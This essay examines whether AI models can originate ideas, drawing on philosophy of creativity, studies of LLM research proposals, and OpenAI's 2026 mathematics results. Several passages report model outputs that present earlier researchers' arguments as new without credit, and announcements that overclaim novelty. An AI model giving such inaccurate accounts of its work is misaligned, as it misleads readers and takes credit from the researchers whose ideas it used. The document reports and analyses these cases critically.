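### Flair, agency and ends

Berys Gaut, a philosopher of art, says that creative people produce new and valuable things by *flair*. Franceschelli and Musolesi explain that flair requires a relevant purpose, understanding, judgement and the ability to evaluate. A cat that knocks over paint may leave a beautiful pattern on the floor, but it doesn't see what is good about the pattern or stop before spoiling it. Gaut and the philosopher Dustin Stokes both make agency a condition of creativity. This condition excludes snowflakes, which can be new and beautiful although nobody made them. Whether it also excludes models depends on which account of agency is correct.

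In the 2023 paper, Franceschelli and Musolesi argued that language models failed the condition about judgement because they didn't assess their own drafts and could revise one only if somebody asked. The later paper describes coding agents that run their programs, correct them and return one only when it meets every requirement. This is a limited kind of judgement, because passing a test doesn't settle whether a result is interesting. A mathematician, for example, also has to decide which of several correct theorems is interesting enough to publish.

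The philosopher Sasha Mudd sets a higher standard in an Aeon essay, which Science and Culture quotes at length. She had heard a computer scientist say that language models optimise and that optimising is intelligence. Mudd thinks this claim revives David Hume's view that reason only serves our desires. She prefers Kant's view that we can also use reason to judge whether a goal is worth having. A rational being can act for the sake of a future "it itself originates and proposes", such as a repaired friendship or a better law, while a system that only optimises must get its goal from elsewhere.

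But people often originate ideas while pursuing goals that others have set. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a large prize for a way of finding longitude at sea, and the carpenter John Harrison spent decades building clocks that kept good time on a moving ship. The ideas in the clocks were his, even though Parliament had set the goal. This is consistent with Kant's account of work. According to *Kant in the 21st Century*, he thought that making something involves two kinds of freedom, one in deciding what to make and the other in producing it. Another essay in Aeon agrees with Kant and Hegel that freedom is what makes people unique, but proposes to understand it by analysing its parts. If freedom has parts, a machine could have Harrison's freedom to find a method without Parliament's freedom to choose the problem.

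Mudd's condition is therefore better suited to originating a goal or a question. Finding the question is often harder than answering it, and Franceschelli and Musolesi quote Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld saying that formulating a problem often matters more than solving it. OpenAI's o3 may have originated a goal in a small way when it was left without a task and chose to study ant colonies.

### An idea on the step of a bus

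Sudden insight is hard to reconcile with these conditions. The mathematician Henri Poincaré described working for weeks on a class of functions and then leaving on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a horse-drawn bus, not thinking about mathematics, he realized that the transformations he had used to define the functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. He felt certain, carried on with a conversation, and checked the result when he got home.

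Poincaré's idea was new to history and valuable. But he wasn't trying to have it at that moment, so in one respect having it wasn't something he did. He also hadn't evaluated it yet, unless his feeling of certainty counts. If an idea has to meet the conditions about agency and judgement at the moment it appears, Poincaré didn't originate this one.

The obvious answer is that the conditions apply to a longer process. Poincaré chose the problem, worked on it, recognised that the idea was important, and checked it afterwards, so he still meets them. But if an idea can turn up in someone's mind and still be his because of what he did before and after, then the random draw that picks a model's tokens doesn't rule out origination. We would have to look at whether the rest of the process involves purpose and judgement, and for an agent that works on one problem for days, some of it might.

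### Everything comes from the training data

People often argue that models can't originate ideas because they learn everything from text people wrote, and so can only repeat or rearrange those people's ideas. Goedecke replies that people are also bounded by their training data, since nobody can have an idea totally separate from everything they have read or experienced. Turing made the same point in his remark about the seed planted by teaching.

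The argument could mean two things. One is that the ingredients of a model's ideas come from its data. This is true, but it applies equally to Harrison, who didn't invent springs or brass. The other is that the ideas themselves are in the data. This doesn't apply to Harrison, because no book contained his clocks, but it needs evidence. That a model learned from text doesn't show that everything it can produce was in the text, just as learning chess from a book doesn't limit a player to the games in the book.

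People still differ from models trained only on text, because they also get data from the world and can find things there that no one has described. Goedecke considers whether big ideas come from experiments, as Archimedes' did in the bath, but points out that mathematics doesn't need a laboratory. A text-only model is therefore at a much greater disadvantage in discovering a new species of beetle than in proving a theorem.

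Reinforcement learning against checked results weakens the argument further. The model learns from its own attempts that pass the check, and these may include steps nobody has written down. Turing pointed out that a teacher who can only reward and punish can't convey more information than the number of rewards and punishments. A thousand results of "pass" or "fail" carry at most a thousand bits, the storage needed for 125 typed characters. So if a model trained this way writes a long proof that appears in no text, the checker can't have supplied the proof and can only have helped to select it.

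But the method can't reward a solution the model never finds. If a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 10 percent of the time, it would find the whole proof about once in ten billion attempts, so the checker would have almost nothing to reward. If practice on easier problems raised its success on each step to 90 percent, it would find the proof about one time in three.

In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Go suits this kind of training because its rules determine who has won. The training changes much less for subjects such as the interpretation of *Hamlet*, where no program can check an answer in that way.

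### Training penalises novelty

A more technical argument concerns what training rewards. For each word of its training text, a base model's penalty is:

penalty = −log₂(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

If the next word in the text is "lower" and the model gave it a probability of 90 percent, the penalty is about 0.15 bits. If the model gave it only 1 percent because it assigned a higher probability to a more unusual word, the penalty is about 6.6 bits. Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude in the 2023 paper that a model's output will differ little from existing text "by design". Given the words "I wrote a new poem this morning:", it will produce something close to what others have written. They add that training on human ratings tends to make the output even less varied.

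This explains well why so much model writing is bland, but it doesn't show that models can't originate ideas, because the training text includes people's new ideas. Training penalizes a model for departing from what the author wrote, which may have been highly original. When a model is first trained on an unusual proof, copying common phrases won't be enough to keep the penalty low. The model has to predict where the proof is going, and a model that could have found the next step itself would do best.

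Schools penalise novelty too. A child who writes that seven eights are fifty-four is marked wrong, yet some children who learn their tables this way become mathematicians. Some scientists even think that children learn mostly by reducing errors in their predictions. If they are right and the argument is sound, people can't originate ideas either. Delacroix takes this as a reason to doubt that their account of children is complete, because it leaves out goals such as play and originality. She may be right, but the argument then depends on showing that a model couldn't acquire such goals in later training.

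Checking the result removes the penalty for unfamiliar solutions, because a strange program that works scores as well as an ordinary one. But it doesn't reward novelty, so when a familiar method passes, training does little to favor a new one. New methods should be more likely on problems where the familiar ones fail. Franceschelli and Musolesi allow for this in their later paper, where they say that a model can't break with the existing understanding of a subject unless fine-tuning has pushed it away from the human pattern it learned. On their account, the limit depends on how developers train a model and doesn't apply to all language models.

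### New ways of seeing need a living body

In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity* (2026), Zappulli argues that creativity starts in perception. He takes his example from the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text from before 221 BCE. A man called Huizi receives a gourd that weighs more than a hundred pounds. He tries to store water in it, but it is too heavy to lift. He splits it to make a ladle, but the ladle is too big to dip into anything, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't make it into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

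Huizi went through the uses for gourds he had learned from his society and got stuck. Zappulli thinks Boden's account leaves out what Zhuangzi did, because it describes creativity as operations on ideas a person already has, which he thinks is also how language models work. He reads the *Zhuangzi* as saying that the world has a structure of its own but doesn't determine how we divide it up, much as one inkblot can look like a bat or a mask. On this reading, creativity is finding a new way to see the world, which takes a living body that interacts with the world and tries out different ways of grasping it.

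Unlike the other two arguments, this one doesn't rule out people, since they have bodies. But Huizi had a body too and didn't see the new use for the gourd, so a body isn't enough. Zhuangzi saw it from Huizi's description alone, after Huizi had destroyed the gourd. Zappulli could reply that Zhuangzi had seen boats and rivers and knew what it is like to float. That is reasonable, but it means that his body supplied the materials, and the new way of seeing came from what he did with them.

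Some changes in how a system represents things don't seem to need a body. The small network that adds on a clock face came to treat numbers as angles on a circle, although nobody had told it to. People have known for centuries that numbers can go round a circle, so this was new only to the network, and it is much simpler than what Zhuangzi did. But the network isn't alive, and it still found a new way of dividing up a problem. Asking a commercial model about the gourd would be a poor test, because the *Zhuangzi* is probably in its training text. A better test would use an object with no such story attached.

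Reinforcement learning against checked results gives a model some of the interaction that Zappulli asks for. A coding agent can represent a problem in one way, run the program, see it fail and try another. The agent still isn't alive, and Zappulli could say that this matters because living things have needs. Huizi, for example, found the gourd useless only because he wanted to carry and scoop water. But an agent told to find a use for a hundred-pound gourd can also fail with the ladle and try something else. Its goal comes from someone else, but so did Harrison's, which Parliament set.

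## New results from models, and whose ideas they are

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited over 100 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The specialists wrote research ideas, and so did a system based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reviewers who didn't know who or what had written each idea rated the model's ideas as more novel than the specialists' and slightly less feasible.

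The system relied heavily on quantity. According to *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025), it looked up relevant papers, wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic and threw out near-duplicates, which left about 200. It then picked the strongest through a tournament of paired comparisons. When Gupta and Pruthi ran the system with only 500 ideas per topic, 138 were distinct, so writing eight times as many ideas produced only about 45 percent more distinct ones.

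### What happened when people tried the ideas

A proposal can sound new and still lead nowhere. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had 43 researchers carry out ideas from the earlier study, 24 from the model and 19 from experts. Each researcher chose some topics and got a random idea from one of them, without learning who or what had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours each on average and wrote short papers, which 58 experts then reviewed without knowing where the ideas came from. These are the average scores out of 10:

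| | Experts' ideas, as proposals | Experts' ideas, carried out | Model's ideas, as proposals | Model's ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Once the ideas were carried out as projects, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. This shows that reviewers had overrated the model's ideas when they could only read the proposals. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores than the experts' ideas, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't show that the experts had better ideas.

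The drop in novelty ratings is odd, because whether an idea is new doesn't depend on whether it works. Perhaps reviewers understood a method better once somebody had built it. Or perhaps a disappointing result lowered their opinion of the whole project, including its originality. In either case, a high novelty rating for a proposal is weak evidence that the idea is new.

Si and colleagues dropped another project because its proposal was so vague that the researcher had to fill in the method with their own ideas. If the project had stayed in the study, its score would partly have measured the researcher's ideas.

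### Looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that a model's research proposals were plagiarised and to look for the originals. The experts examined 50 documents, most of them new proposals from the system that Si and colleagues had used. They found that 18 either matched an earlier paper's method step by step or took a large part of their method from two or three papers without credit. The researchers who wrote the earlier papers confirmed this for 12 of the 18, or 24 percent of the 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the original researchers for the other six.

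One of the 12 was a proposal that the 2024 study had published as an example of the model's work. Its "resonance graph" corresponded to what a 2023 paper called a "weighted adjacency matrix", and its other steps also matched the paper's. The 2024 reviewers missed this, probably because nobody had asked them to look for it.

The study had no human-written proposals for comparison. Experts who assumed that their colleagues' proposals were plagiarised would surely find some borrowing there too, so we can't tell from the 24 percent figure whether models borrow more than people do. A match also doesn't prove copying, since two people can have the same idea independently. But the 2023 paper came out before the model's training ended, and the system searched the literature while it worked. In Boden's terms, a reworded version of that paper's method wasn't new to history and may not have been new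 to the model either.

### A thousand rounds of conversation

All these trials used models from 2024 and asked for one idea at a time. Turing asked whether a machine could go on from one idea to many more, as in a chain reaction. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, tested this by letting three copies of a model talk to one another for 1,000 rounds without a topic, a task or outside information. They ran the test three times on each of five models, including the recent GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

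To measure how far a conversation moved, they used a separate program to turn each block of ten rounds into a vector, with similar vectors for texts of similar meaning. They then compared each block with the first one:

distance = 1 − cosine of the angle between the two vectors

The distance is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the start was only 0.19, so the models stayed close to where they had begun even though they kept using new words. Reddit discussions matched for topic and length were more varied.

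Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of remedy, mostly in shorter conversations. They mixed models from different companies, asked for more variety, changed the number of participants and inserted random disturbances every 30 rounds. None reliably helped. Raising the randomness setting from 0 to 2 gave Microsoft's Phi-4 about 36 times the vocabulary, but its average distance from the start fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Training a model to be more varied made separate conversations less alike, but only because each broke down into different nonsense. A single model talking to itself settled in much the same way.

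They suggest that the models increasingly repeated what was already in the conversation. In Llama 3 8B, some of the components that became more active over the rounds were copying circuits, like the one that follows "Michael" with "Jordan". They conclude that these systems are like Turing's piano string, not his chain reaction.

This is good evidence that a closed conversation with no set subject doesn't move far from where it started, which Szeider's ten-cycle runs of agents without a task were too short to show. However, the measure tracks changes of subject better than ideas. By this measure, a mathematician who spent ten years on one theorem would stay close to where she began, though she might have hundreds of ideas about it. The comparison with Reddit is also uneven, because Reddit users read the news and talk to their neighbours, while the models got new input only from each other.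 Kong and colleagues say they didn't test whether such systems can produce new knowledge.

### Open problems in mathematics

A mathematical problem is a definite question, and a model working on one can detect when an attempt has failed. Mathematics is also where companies have made their largest claims about new results.

One early claim was a mistake. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that an OpenAI manager announced in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding solutions that other people had already published.

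The next claim held up much better. In 1946 Erdős made a conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026.

To make such claims easier to compare, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave models a fixed list of 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Bloom chose them from 652 for their interest and difficulty, requiring that a human solution to each would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 percent).

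By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a single OpenAI release, according to the website for the test, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). No proof of any of the 68 was known in August, so a model trained before then couldn't have copied one from its training text, though it could still have found the methods there. Epoch AI also gave the models it tested a library of 476,000 mathematics papers to consult.

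### The October papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model, on 372 groups of results. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. The model had tried about 4,000 problems in all.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* explains that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one paper and that two others depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* says the changes concerned proofs, hypotheses and citations. Mathematics published by people also contains errors, and Leech and colleagues call repairs normal at this level.

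About 42 percent of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean. Such a proof leaves very little doubt that the formal statement is true, but someone still has to check that it matches the original problem. For the 68 Erdős problems, Bloom reviewed every statement that a program had translated. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed the match for OpenAI's results.

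Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), from late November, reports what mathematicians thought of the rest. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the papers AI garbage. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that others cited earlier work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

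### New concepts or familiar methods

OpenAI had already published ten results from Astra in August, and experts traced two of them to earlier work. One was about how tightly balls can fit into a box in a thousand or more dimensions. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the proof depended on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator had published in 2016. The OpenAI paper presented the argument as its own, and Miller called this plagiarism. OpenAI said it was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians and would update the paper.

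The other result was about groups, which are sets of mathematical objects that combine according to certain rules. A group is "sofic" if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way, and mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic. The OpenAI paper described a group that isn't. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge was stunned until he read the proof as closely as he would have read a human's. He and his colleagues found that the main step combined ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, still called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

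This is a good example of combination in Boden's sense. Anybody could have put the two papers together during the seven years before Astra did, but the result settled a question that neither paper had alone. It seems that the combination was new and the ideas in it belonged to other people. OpenAI was wrong to say in its announcement that there had been no progress on these problems for at least a decade.

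According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), that summer's AI results generally fall into two categories, counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. The non-sofic group belongs in both. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems* similarly says that machines mostly solve well-defined problems whose proofs have something in common with proofs they have learned from, and that inventing new concepts and theoretical frameworks is "quite another matter".

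It is less clear that this describes the October papers, since only 78 of the 372 results, or 21 percent, are counterexamples. One paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected with the prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. In The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich says a human who did this would get a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, "no questions asked".

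His remark is about the result's importance, and even a very important proof can use familiar methods. Somebody has to understand a manuscript to find out whether it contains a new concept, and experts can't yet follow some of these manuscripts. If a model did introduce a new concept in one of them, people might not notice for years, as happened with Mendel's laws.

### Four kinds of credit

People who argue about whether a model "made" a discovery often have different contributions in mind. Somebody has to ask the question, supply the material, have the decisive idea and recognise that it works. One person can do all four, but they are sometimes split between people. Harrison had the decisive ideas for his clocks, but Parliament asked the question and sailors had to test the clocks at sea.

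The questions in mathematics have mostly come from people. Erdős posed his own problems, and group theorists asked about soficity long before language models existed. But some questions in the October papers were very specific or went against what experts believed, and several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested the model had posed these questions itself. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. A month earlier, Sutherland had said in Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) that work by Anthropic's Claude showed AI could do interesting research "as opposed to just solving specific problems that are fed into it".

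If these mathematicians are right, the model deserves some credit for finding the questions, the part of the work that Einstein and Infeld thought mattered most. How much credit depends on how it found them. A program could produce thousands of narrow variations on published problems and keep those it managed to solve. Choosing a question because the answer would explain something is much harder. OpenAI has published the prompts for very few of these results, so outsiders can't tell which method the model used.

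The material also comes from people, apart from whatever a model works out along the way. The decisive idea can still be the model's own, just as Harrison's ideas were his own even though he didn't invent brass. But it is hard to tell where the material ends and the idea begins, especially when a model leaves out its sources. Miller recognised his own argument in the paper about balls and boxes, but a reader who didn't know his work would have credited Astra.

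A bigger dispute of this kind is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. In September OpenAI published a claimed solution to a famous problem about them. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Checking whether the proof is correct can't settle whose ideas it used.

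There is fairly good evidence that the decisive idea sometimes comes from the model. Goedecke's random number generator finds large primes only because another program rejects everything else. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The 372 results came from about 4,000 problems, or about one in eleven. A program that wrote random proofs would never come close to that rate, because almost every string of symbols proves nothing. The model must be rejecting most of the bad ideas itself or not generating them. These are OpenAI's own figures, and more than half of the results had no Lean proof, but the argument would hold even if many of those turned out to be wrong.

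Recognising that an idea works means checking that it is correct and judging whether it is worth having. Lean can check a proof without anyone having to understand it, but it can't judge whether the theorem is worth having. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI chose which results were significant enough to publish. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Terence Tao warns that proofs may arrive faster than anyone can review them, and says that mathematicians will have to decide which results matter. Models could help with this, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier findings that models reviewing papers put too much weight on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared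 with experts.

### An enzyme, and who may own an invention

The same division applies outside mathematics. Suppose a company announces that its model helped discover what a group of enzymes does, and a university laboratory replies that it had studied the enzymes for years and given the model its findings.

The laboratory would then have supplied important material, and it had probably asked the question already. Who had the decisive idea would depend on what the findings contained. If they already showed what the enzymes do, the model may only have put the laboratory's conclusion into words. If they were puzzling measurements and the model first suggested an explanation, the idea was the model's. A record of exactly what the laboratory told the model, and when, would help considerably to settle whose idea it was. A proof checker can't confirm an enzyme's function, so people would also have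 to do experiments to find out whether the idea was right.

The law assigns credit differently because it has to decide who may own a result. In American patent law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention, and courts define conception as forming "a definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human being can be an inventor, and guidance from the US Patent and Trademark Office in November 2025 treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment. A chemist who asks a model for a new drug and gets a molecule she had never thought of may therefore have trouble patenting it, since setting a goal isn't the same as conceiving the molecule. On copyright, the US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone don't give users enough control to be the authors of what a model produces, although they can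 own what they add or creatively rearrange. Under either law, nobody may own the output. That doesn't mean nobody originated it, because these laws were written to reward people, and neither lets anyone own a theorem, even the person who first proved it.

### Philosophy, where there is no proof checker

Philosophers who use models in their research sometimes argue that nobody would care how somebody found a cure for cancer, as long as it worked. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, Kaufman thinks the comparison fails because philosophy will never accumulate agreed truths. Philosophers have disagreed about free will for millennia, and theories keep coming back after supposedly being refuted. He thinks philosophy has more in common with literature, where it matters a great deal whose voice we are hearing.

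Some replies to Kaufman dispute the comparison. One points out that philosophers used to argue about whether matter is made of atoms, and that questions like this leave philosophy once somebody answers them. Another, by A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, says that philosophers do accumulate one kind of result, knowledge of which arguments fail and why. Much of the work is trying one objection after another against a view until one succeeds, and Jimenez-Cordero expects models to become very good at this.

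Kaufman may be right about what makes philosophy worth reading, but his argument doesn't show that a model couldn't originate a philosophical argument. If philosophers were given a new, unsigned objection to the Chinese room, they could discuss whether it worked without knowing who or what wrote it, though they would still face the harder problem of how to tell whether it did.

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a system that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are developing to research philosophical questions. It breaks each argument into premises and claims about how those premises support the conclusion, looks for objections, and keeps the results for later use. It also uses Lean to check arguments it has formalized.

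If someone put Searle's argument into the proof assistant Lean, it could confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but hardly anyone disputes that. People dispute the third premise, that manipulating symbols by shape isn't enough for having contents, which Lean would treat as an assumption and not check.

The trials of research ideas suggest that this problem is serious. Reviewers liked the model's proposals at first, but not after someone had spent a hundred hours trying each one out. Most philosophical arguments never get such a test, so if a model's argument is worse than it seems, only other philosophers can find out, and they may take decades. They would also have to look for its sources, since an argument that seems new may be a rewording of one from a little-read journal. Justin Weinberg, who introduces Clay's post on the website Daily Nous, mentions that Clay wrote it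 with the help of an AI. If the post contains a new idea, readers can't tell from the text whether Clay or the AI had it.
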